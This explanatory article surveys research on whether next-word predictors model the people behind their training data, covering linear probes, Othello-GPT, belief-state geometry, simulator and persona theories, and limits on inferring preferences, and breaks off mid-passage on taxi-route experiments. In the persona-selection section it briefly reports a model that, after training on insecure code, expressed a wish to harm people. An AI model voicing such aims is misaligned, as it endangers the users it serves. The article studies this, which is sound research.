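# Do predictors trained on human-generated data model the people behind it?

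## What it would mean for a predictor to model people

A predictor is a model that forecasts the next item in a record, such as the next word of a text, the next move of a game or next month's inflation. People made many of these records, which show what they did but usually not who they were, what they knew or what they wanted. Machine-learning researchers and economists have both asked, in different terms, whether a model fitted to such a record also contains anything about the people who made it.

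Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to continue the move lists of 16 million human games, one character at a time. The network never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Yet Karvonen could tell from its internal numbers whether White was a weak player or a strong one, considerably better than from those of an untrained copy. Saying that the network models the players' skill combines several claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

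### How a predictor learns, and what the record leaves out

Training requires no information about what the record means. The network takes the items so far as input and outputs a probability for every possible next item; formally, it is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). The training program compares this with the item that actually came next and computes a penalty, usually −log p of that item, which is small if the network gave the item a probability of one half and large if it gave one in a thousand. The penalty contains no term for a player, a board or an author. The program then shifts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how input becomes output, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats the process many millions of times.

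A latent variable is something that shapes the data without appearing in it. For example, a player's skill is a latent variable in a file that records only moves. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a simpler example, an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each unsigned article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. A model that ignored authorship could get the overall mixture of propositions right but would still predict badly within an article, because four propositions from the A set make a fifth from the same set much more likely. Estimating the author's type therefore lowers the penalty, even though the type never appears in the data.

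### Reduced-form and structural models

Economists distinguish two ways of fitting a record of behaviour. A reduced-form model describes the relations between observed quantities and leaves out the decisions behind them. A structural model starts from the agents' aims, constraints and expectations and derives the observed relations from those. (An agent, here, is any person or organisation whose choices produced the data.)

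Suppose that shopkeepers want their prices to keep pace with inflation, so each year they raise them by the inflation they expect. Suppose also that, given how the central bank behaves, 80% of one year's inflation carries over into the next, and that the shopkeepers have noticed. Then

price rise = expected inflation = 0.8 × this year's inflation.

A reduced-form model fitted to this record contains the number 0.8, and it forecasts very well. A structural model represents the shopkeepers' aim and the central bank's behaviour separately, and derives 0.8 from the two together. Suppose the bank then adopts a stricter rule, under which only 20% of inflation carries over. Once the shopkeepers notice, they multiply by 0.2. Given the bank's new rule, the structural model yields 0.2 immediately, while the reduced-form model keeps yielding 0.8 until there are enough new data to refit it.

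Two rules changed in that example. A decision rule is how an agent turns its situation and expectations into an action, such as "expect four fifths of this year's inflation to persist, and raise prices by that much". A policy regime is the rule that a government, central bank or other authority follows. The bank changed its regime, and the shopkeepers changed their decision rule in response, though what they wanted stayed the same. The word "policy" can be confusing because machine-learning writers use it for the rule that any agent follows, while economists use it for what the authority does.

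The training procedure does not determine which kind of model a neural network becomes. Nobody labels the network's weights, so researchers have to examine its internals to find out.

### Linear probes and the untrained network

Their usual tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether some fact can be read from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The researcher freezes the trained network and runs it on games from outside its training data. At a chosen point in each game, the researcher records the activations of one layer, which are 512 numbers in the board-game networks described here, and labels them with the fact in question, such as whether a certain square is empty. The probe learns to predict the label from a weighted sum of these numbers. The researcher then scores the probe on games that were not used to fit it.

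The probe is restricted to weighted sums because a more powerful one might compute or memorise the fact itself, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) warn in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. We would then learn little about the network from the probe's success.

Even a linear probe can mislead, because a network with random weights still passes on much of its input in scrambled form, and a probe can often unscramble it. The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network of the same design and attribute only the difference to training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied this test to BERT, an older language model. A probe for whether a film review was favourable did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not, at any layer, distinguish it from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies.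 A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) report a similar result in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, which studied a network that designs molecules. Probes recovered every chemical property they tested about as well from an untrained network as from the trained one.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this: with enough random features, almost any smooth quantity is close to a weighted sum of them. In the paper's simulation, an untrained network needed to be only about 100 units wide for a linear probe to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly.

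It also matters which part of the network the researcher randomises. In a test on the locations of places, *Dead Salmons* kept a small language model's trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. The trained layers added to this, by well more than chance at the end of the network. If the trained model had been compared only with guessing, the embeddings' contribution would have been attributed to those layers too.

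### Othello-GPT and the use of interventions

These methods became widely known in 2022 and 2023 through Othello-GPT, a network that researchers still use as a test case. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written only as a list of squares. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

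They then looked for the board inside the network. Linear probes trained to classify each square as "black", "white" or "empty" had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on a random network. A slightly more powerful, nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on the random network, which is still much better than the 47% error rate from always answering "empty".

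Nanda and colleagues found why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes each disc relative to the player about to move, as "mine" or "yours", and with those labels a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. A probe for human traits may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong categories, since a probe tests only the categories the researcher thought of.

Even a very accurate probe shows only a correlation. An intervention tests whether the network's output depends on what the probe found. Li and colleagues chose a disc and altered the activations in small steps until the probe reported the opposite colour. They let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions the average number of wrong predictions was 0.12, against 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked on boards that no legal game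 could produce, where the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simple addition,

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the list of activations, p the direction that the probe had found for "mine" or "yours", and α a number that sets the strength of the push.

These results are the standard evidence that a predictor can contain a world model, an internal representation of the state and workings of whatever produces the data. However, in the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. The network may have used a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data without being the process that produced it. For example, it could predict any empty square, since most of them are legal moves late in a game. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in this phase, so the network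 may have used both the board and a shortcut.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses can be much larger than this. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for the birth years of named people to Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved accordingly. The prediction did not do so for an ordinary least-squares probe, even though that probe was the most accurate on the data they fitted it to. The squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights decoded the birth years less accurately but cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction they had optimised for its effect on the output.

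The explanation lies in the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction v in the activations:

weight = cov(v, target) / (var(v) + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, a direction along which the activations hardly vary gets an enormous weight from a trace of correlation, even if nothing later in the network depends on it. A failed intervention can therefore mean that the probe was bad, and says little about the network until someone has tried a better one.

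### From random games to human ones

The games in Othello-GPT's main training set had no players with skills or aims, so the best evidence from Othello is about modeling a board and its rules, not people. The same methods did worse when the games came from people. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 championship games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe had an error of 9.4%. Karvonen reports that the linear-probe techniques gave poor results on a network trained on human games.

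Human play may be harder to model, or there may have been too few games. Karvonen suspected the latter and turned to chess, where 16 million human games were enough for probes and interventions on the board to work. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) lends this some support. It reports results for seven language models trained on Othello. With 20,000 games each, every model made fewer illegal moves after training on human games than after training on random ones. With all the data, where the two sets differed in size, roughly 3 to 14% of moves were illegal after training on human games and below 0.1% after training on random ones. These figures measure only legality and don't test whether a probe could find the board.

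Li and colleagues did find one hint that a network had learned more than the rules. When they measured how much each square contributed to a prediction, the network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the one trained on championship games also depended on many others, as one would expect if the moves had a strategy behind them.

### Four claims about the people behind the data

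"The predictor models the people" can mean any of the following, in increasing order of strength.

1. *Decoding.* A probe can read facts about the agent from the predictor's activations, and reads them better than from an untrained network.
2. *Use.* The forecast depends on those facts, so that altering them inside the network alters the forecast in the expected way.
3. *Organisation.* The facts form an account of an agent, in which what it knows, what it believes and what it wants are separate and together lead to its actions.
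4. *Adjustment.* When the agent's circumstances change, the forecast changes as the agent's behaviour does.

Andreas's encyclopedia is an example of the weaker end. After training a small network on 10,000 articles, Andreas could read the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Starting the network from its average state on A-type articles made it produce A-type propositions 89% of the time, which is good evidence that it uses its representation of the author's type. The 98% figure is harder to judge without an untrained network for comparison, because the opening propositions largely reveal the author's type and even random weights might preserve them.

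*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a reason to treat decoding and use as separate steps. The philosopher Cameron Yetman counts an internal state as a representation of something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map used just to soak up spilled milk meets only the first condition. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to beliefs or knowledge, and the claim of organisation begins with that question.

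Andreas borrows a scheme for modeling an agent from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The agent has beliefs, which are probabilities over states of the world, and desires, which rank possible outcomes. Together they produce intentions, which produce actions. To tell beliefs from desires, Andreas suggests that a belief should carry a lot of information about what the agent has observed, whereas a desire should be independent of those observations but still informative about what the agent does. In chess, for example, a player who leaves the queen under attack may have missed the threat, may be offering a sacrifice or may want to lose. A predictor can use a single number for playing strength to help predict the next move without distinguishing these cases.

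To forecast correctly in the shopkeepers' example, a predictor has to adjust. A network could encode how strongly each shopkeeper reacts to inflation and use that in every forecast, yet still have the old 0.8 built in. The four claims don't strictly build on one another, though, because a predictor whose training data covered many policy regimes might adjust correctly with nothing inside it that resembles an aim.

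### Three positions

Andreas and others hold that good prediction requires inferring the agents behind the data. They expect a sufficiently good predictor to represent beliefs, desires and intentions, because these shape what comes next in the record. Sceptics reply that a predictor can forecast accurately from regularities in behaviour alone, without representing anything about the people themselves. In economics, the Lucas critique, from Robert Lucas's 1976 paper, holds that even a model that fits past behaviour extremely well will fail when a new policy regime leads people to change their decision rules.

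## The case that good prediction requires inferring who is acting

People in the same situation act differently, so knowing who is acting helps a predictor. A person's earlier actions are evidence of who they are, and the case for inferring agents depends on how much that evidence improves prediction.

### The forecast as a sum over agents

If the next action depends on who is acting, the rules of probability give

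P(next action | past) = Σₐ P(a | past) × P(next action | a, past),

where a runs over the possible agents. P(a | past) is the probability that the agent is a, given what has happened so far, and P(next action | a, past) is the chance that a would take this action next. The forecast is therefore a weighted average of what each agent would do. Bayes' rule supplies the weights: after every action, multiply each agent's weight by the chance that this agent would have acted that way, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

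Suppose that strong chess players find the best move 80% of the time and weak ones 40%, and that half of all players are strong. Before the first move, the chance of a best move is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. The player then finds the best move three times in a row. A strong player does so with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a weak one with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the probability that the player is strong rises to

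0.512 / (0.512 + 0.064) = 0.89,

and the forecast for the fourth move rises to 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the player then misses the best move, the probability of a strong player falls to 0.73 and the forecast to 0.69, because weak players miss it three times as often.

A predictor that ignored the player would still forecast 0.60 after the three best moves. Its average penalty on the fourth move would be 0.61 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.56 for the predictor that updates. The difference on one move is small, but it recurs over millions of games, and training favours whatever lowers the penalty. Updating has no advantage where all agents act alike. If only one move is legal, for example, knowing the player doesn't improve the forecast, and nothing can be learned about the player from the move.

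### Belief states

The players in this example never change, whereas real people learn, tire and change their minds. To handle this, theorists use a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The belief state is the list of probabilities over the hidden states, given the symbols so far, and it contains everything that the past can tell us about the future. Let η be the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. After the symbol x, the new belief state is

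η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of x under the old belief state, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. For the chess players, who never switch type, this is just Bayes' rule, and one best move turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.67, 0.33).

The "beliefs" here are an ideal observer's beliefs about the process, not the beliefs of a person in the data. They would be about a chess player's beliefs only if those were among the hidden states.

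A belief state can contain more than the next forecast requires. For example, suppose a process repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle and sees "01" can be certain that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" knows only that the next symbol is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal chances. Both should forecast a 50% chance of a 0. For the symbol after that, the chance of a 0 is 100% for the first observer and 25% for the second. A predictor that discarded this difference would make a worse forecast one step later.

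### The Mess3 experiment

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether networks trained only to predict the next symbol contain such belief states. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and its residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The paper's main process, Mess3, has three hidden states, each paired with one of the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter paired with the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

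An observer starts from equal probabilities. After one A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A makes it about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a B makes it about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Because the three probabilities sum to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter moves all the points in the triangle by a fixed rule, so the reachable points form a fractal made of three distorted copies of itself, each made of smaller copies. The theory predicts the fractal's exact shape before anyone trains a network.

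Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a context of ten letters and fitted a linear regression from its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, which suggests it didn't come from the architecture or the initial random weights. The regression error fell as the network's forecasts improved. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so an arbitrary projection of 64 numbers would not have produced the shape.

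A weakness of Mess3 as a test, though, is that a network representing only its next-letter probabilities would contain the same fractal. The probability that the next letter is A is about 0.11 + 0.66η₁, where η₁ is the probability of the first hidden state, and each of the other letters depends on its own hidden state in the same way.

Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit forecast. No single layer represented them well, but all the layers together did. Distances between belief states in the network matched the true distances with an R² (the share of variation a fit accounts for) of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-bit forecasts. This is better evidence that the network retains more than the next forecast, although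 a regression on all the layers has several times as many inputs to fit with.

Shai and colleagues decoded information from the activations but did not intervene on them. Their results suggest that, if each user in the training data is treated as a separate component of one large process, a predictor would have to infer both which user was writing and what state that user was in.

### Several agents, and pretrained language models

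*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later traced how a transformer trained on Mess3 computes belief states. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so it can't simply apply the update letter by letter. Instead, this one adds up contributions from earlier letters, with weights that shrink with distance and hardly depend on which letters they are. The intermediate result is a different fractal from the predicted one, which appears only in the final layer.

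Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, come closest to the question of who is acting. They simulated pairs of agents in which each agent's output was the other's input, and trained a transformer on the joint record. A linear probe recovered a separate belief state for each agent, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different history. This moved the network's forecast about 98% of the way to the one that exact Bayesian calculation gives for the altered beliefs. Such edits did not work well for some other processes they tried.

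Keeping a separate belief about each agent also saves space. In a version of the game of telephone, where each agent hears what another has said, separate beliefs about N agents take 8N numbers, while one joint belief takes 9ᴺ − 1. For five agents, that is 40 numbers instead of 59,048. With three or more agents, the networks used almost exactly as many dimensions as separate beliefs would need.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this to people. When Ehrlich and colleagues left one agent's actions out of the record in another simulation, the beliefs no longer separated, and the ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Records of human behaviour usually omit much of what people were responding to. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint record, even one of temperature and rainfall, can be described as agents responding to each other. A network that divides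 its data in this way has therefore not necessarily found anything like a person.

All these networks had trained on the process they were predicting. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six existing language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed themselves. The language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more than the next-letter probabilities could explain. The raw scores make the result look stronger than it is, because probes also did surprisingly well on strings in which each letter depended at most on the one before.

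When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief state over the last ten letters, the forecast shifted to match it. Random belief states had no such effect. The belief state includes the next-letter probabilities, so those probabilities alone may have driven the change. They leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later forecasts.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known one. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking documents, Jerpelea nudged its activations at every word or word fragment in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents alone. A probe on this transformer identified the active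 direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up and about 13% for guessing.

The probe's R² for the full belief state was only 0.49, and it was 0.41 for a network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random. Most of what the probe found was therefore information about the current direction rather than about how the direction tends to change. However, there was other evidence that the network had learned how the direction tends to change, because the true arrangement of the eight states in a ring fitted its average activations best out of the 2,520 possible.

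Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for belief states that nobody had planted there. Of 13 candidates, 5 predicted the next word better as a mixture of states than through any single feature. An intervention supported only one of these 5, which seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

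### Andreas's thesis about language models

Belief states could concern anything hidden. Andreas makes the more specific claim that, in text, they should concern the beliefs (B), desires (D) and intentions (I) of writers. Applied to text, Bratman's scheme becomes

P(text) = Σ P(B, D) × P(I | B, D) × P(text | I),

where the sum runs over all beliefs, desires and intentions. The language model learns to approximate only the left-hand side. Andreas expects it to develop internal counterparts of B, D and I for the same reason that language models learn grammar, which nobody labels for them either.

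He gives the example of a text that begins by claiming there is evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so a predictor can't rely on having seen the continuation before. It has to work out what else someone who does believe it would probably believe.

Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the mental states of the writer, or of people in the text, and that these representations then influence the output as a person's intentions influence what they say. He prompted a version of GPT-3 to continue a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the continuation described Pat as expecting them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it described Pat as expecting the ball to land first but added that this was wrong, which distinguished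 Pat's belief from the physical fact.

The same GPT-3 model also produced a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, although she had always made it for them when they were a child. No coherent author would write that, and Andreas treats such errors as failures to infer a coherent author.

Andreas also does not regard the language model as an agent. When he sampled articles from his encyclopedia network, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets of propositions. The network could continue an article by any of these authors, but it had no consistent view of its own.

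### Simulators and personas

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, takes this separation further by comparing a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern people and falling rocks but are distinct from both. Similarly, a language model is a rule for continuing text and is distinct from the characters in that text. If we repeatedly pick a word from the model's forecast and add it to the text, we get a story whose characters appear, pursue goals and vanish. janus calls the model a *simulator* and the characters *simulacra*.

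A character's goals are therefore not the model's goals, and one model can produce characters with opposite aims in the same scene. A model can also produce agents of any ability up to its own. A model that predicts better doesn't necessarily imitate better agents, since predicting chess games well includes predicting the blunders of weak players.

janus rejects the idea that the model just selects one of the people in its training data and copies them. Most prompts never occurred in training, and each new word changes what the model is continuing. In terms of the sum over agents, the possible agents include any character that the learned rule can produce, whether or not such a person ever wrote anything. The essay also raises two problems for its own view. The text leaves out much of what determined the writer's next word, and several different rules may fit the training data equally well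 but diverge elsewhere.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that modeling the author isn't enough to predict a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect a capable model to represent the world around the writer as well, in less detail further away. What the model infers about a person's motives from an action then depends on what other information it has. In their example, a model is told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he wants to be near his family. If it also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead.

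Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a version of this view. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from its training text, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users interact with. They illustrate the first step with a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. They argue that a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know to continue the story.

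The formal version of *The persona selection model* treats the further training as evidence about the Assistant's character. The calculation is the same as in the chess example, but with characters instead of players. Training on a response y to a prompt x raises the weight of personas that would have answered x with y and lowers the weight of the others.

Marks and colleagues use the persona selection model to explain some odd results. A language model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying the United States had 38 states. Training a model to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm people, but not when users in the training data asked for insecure code. In each case the model generalised as if it had inferred what kind of person would respond that way. Since these results came before the persona selection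 model, they support it less strongly than successful predictions would. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains an AI system's behaviour.

### Predicting many people and being one

A predictor of people need not resemble a person. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She has to know how they differ, but she doesn't need to get drunk herself. Being drunk might make her confuse them and predict worse, so training that rewarded good predictions would select against it.

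The sum over agents leads to the same conclusion. After three best moves, the chess predictor gives a probability of 0.76 that the next move will also be the best one, but no player in the example finds the best move 76% of the time. The predictor has to estimate how likely each player is to be the one moving, which neither player has to do.

The essay accepts that people often predict someone's anger by imagining being angry themselves. This works because human brains are alike, so one person's brain can serve as a model of another's. A language model doesn't start with a similar brain to use as a template, so the essay predicts that it will find other methods.

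In some cases prediction is also much harder than writing. In the discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one reader mentions web pages that explain RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. The writer of a worked example can choose two primes and multiply them. If the page gives the product before the primes, a perfect predictor would have to factor it. Yudkowsky argues from such cases that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability. Some readers object that predicting text and being human can't be compared in difficulty, and others that no real network will get close to perfect prediction.

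Both the essay and the persona selection model treat the network and its characters as different things, but they differ on what we can learn from the characters. Marks and colleagues find it useful to reason about the Assistant as one would about a person, and cite evidence that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for human characters in text. According to the essay, a convincing performance is little evidence of what produces it, and anyone who thinks the two are alike needs a further argument.

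### What the derivation guarantees

The sum over agents holds for any record and any way of sorting agents into types, so on its own it can't show that a network has learned about people. It does constrain a predictor whose forecasts are as good as possible at every point, because such a predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different probabilities for anything later in the record. If the games of strong and weak players tend to continue differently, for example, the predictor must have information about skill available in some form. Shai and colleagues cite a proof of this for recurrent networks, which carry everything they remember in a single state. For transformers, which can look back at the earlier text, the claim is a hypothesis that the experiments support.

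"In some form" is a weak condition, since a running count of best moves would produce the same 0.76. We also chose the labels, and the figures of 80% and 40% could equally describe one player who is sometimes rested and sometimes tired, or games with easy and difficult positions. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate any given record, and optimal prediction doesn't require the one whose hidden states correspond to people. The predictor can't distinguish two people who would act alike in every recorded situation, however different their reasons.

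Real predictors also fall short of the optimum. Shai and colleagues point out that the full belief state for a board game or for natural language would have more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress it. Training favours keeping the information that most improves prediction, which may include a writer's language and topic long before it includes what the writer wants.

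The derivation also assumes that P(next action | a, past) is the same as in the training data. Strong players find the best move 80% of the time under a particular time limit. If the organisers halve that limit, both the 80% and the 40% will probably change. A predictor could then identify the player correctly and still get the forecast wrong, unless it had also learned how players use their time.

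## The case that predictors capture behaviour without the person

Sceptics can accept the mathematics of belief states and still deny that a good predictor models anyone. They point out that simply tracking past behaviour can produce the same forecasts, that behaviour doesn't reveal what people want, and that trained networks often rely on shortcuts.

### A tally that matches the ideal forecast

In the example of strong and weak chess players, a predictor can reach the ideal forecast without any reference to players. Start a score r at 1, double it after every best move and divide it by three after every miss. Then

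P(best move next) = (0.8r + 0.4) / (r + 1).

After three best moves, r is 8 and the forecast is 0.76, the same as with Bayes' rule. The two methods agree on every possible game because r is the odds that the player is strong.

Probes and interventions can't separate the two descriptions either. The logarithm of the odds is

ln r = 0.69 × (number of best moves) − 1.10 × (number of misses),

so a linear probe for the player's strength would succeed on a network that did nothing but count. If a researcher increased the count of best moves inside the network, the forecast would rise exactly as it would for a predictor that had become surer of the player's strength. The sceptic concludes that the evidence for a "model of the player" is only evidence of counting.

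However, if the score and the belief are the same quantity, a network that contains one also contains the other. Going further requires a standard for what counts as a model, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. An internal state contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps it to some understandable feature of the world. To exclude trivial cases, they call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the feature from the input, and "emergent" only if none recovers it from the output. The model is "causal" if it affects some aspect of the output. Accuracy alone isn't enough, so they would not say that a lookup table has a model of tic-tac-toe, even if it predicted every board perfectly.

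The chess tally fails this test. Its forecast equals 0.4 + 0.4 × P(strong), so its estimate of strength is just the forecast on a different scale. A real chess network has to estimate the quality of moves from a bare list and then forecast many kinds of behaviour. Suppose that strong players resign in 70% of lost positions and weak players in 20%. A predictor with a separate tally for each kind of event would give a 45% chance that a player resigns in their first lost position. A predictor that carried over its estimate of strength from three best moves would give 64%. A tally with extra rules linking one kind of event to another could do the same, but 20 kinds of event would need 190 such rules, one for each pair, while a single estimate of strength needs only 20 links. An estimate that many forecasts share is much closer to what we ordinarily mean by a judgement about a player.

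A predictor's model of a person can leave out most of that person. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. They count this neuron's value as a model of the writer's state of mind, although it doesn't determine the next character. For general-purpose systems, they suspect that we can hope to find only models that apply in some contexts. By this standard, a chess network's estimate of a player's strength could be a model of the player in one respect. It would not support the stronger claim of organisation, which requires the network to separate what players want from how well they pursue it.

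### Wants and mistakes

That separation is impossible from behaviour alone, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split the causes of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. A planner p turns those wants into actions, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the decision rule:

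p(R) = decision rule.

Suppose that a chess player makes sound moves when there is plenty of time and blunders when time is short. At least four accounts fit:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Well with plenty of time, badly in a hurry |
| To lose | Badly with plenty of time, well in a hurry |
| To make sound moves with plenty of time and blunders in a hurry | Perfectly |
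| Nothing | By a fixed habit |

All four accounts imply the same move in every position, so no record of this player's games can rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any wants and any behaviour, some planner turns those wants into that behaviour. The proof needs only a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the agent wants. They assume that the observer can already predict the agent perfectly, so a longer record would not help.

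Choosing the simplest account doesn't settle whether the player wants to win or to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account, and they prove that reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the second row of the table, adds hardly any length. They also argue, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are longer than those in the last two rows. Every account has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the behaviour's own description. The last two rows add almost nothing to that description, which puts them among the simplest, while a sensible account has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain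 why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

So a predictor incurs the same training penalty for all four accounts. If training also favours compact solutions, it may favour the habit. Accurate forecasts therefore can't show that a network represents what people want.

But the result applies equally to human observers, and people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not get these from watching behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the result to mean that any method must either assume or learn from data how wants lead to behaviour. Text might help a language model learn this, because people write down explanations such as "I wanted to win but ran out of time". A sceptic could answer that writing is behaviour too,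 so the same theorem applies to it.

Fairly weak assumptions can rule out many reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour for their wants. It keeps the reward functions that respect this limit for every person, so adding people can only shrink the set. A strict enough limit would exclude the chess player who wants to lose, but not the last two rows of the table. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) assumes instead that the agent gets better at pursuing a fixed aim. It guarantees that an observer will learn the aim in some settings, and proves that no such guarantee is possible in others. A chess player who stopped blundering with experience had probably been making mistakes rather than trying to lose.

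A predictor may not need to identify a person's reward function completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that what an observer infers can carry over to new environments even without full identification, if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes.

### Taxi routes

The arguments so far concern what a predictor could learn in principle. To find out what networks learn in practice, researchers have used domains where they know the correct answer. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. They started from taxi records, which gave only the pick-up and drop-off points, so they generated the routes themselves. They made three sets: shortest routes, shortest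 routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. Each network learned to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far.

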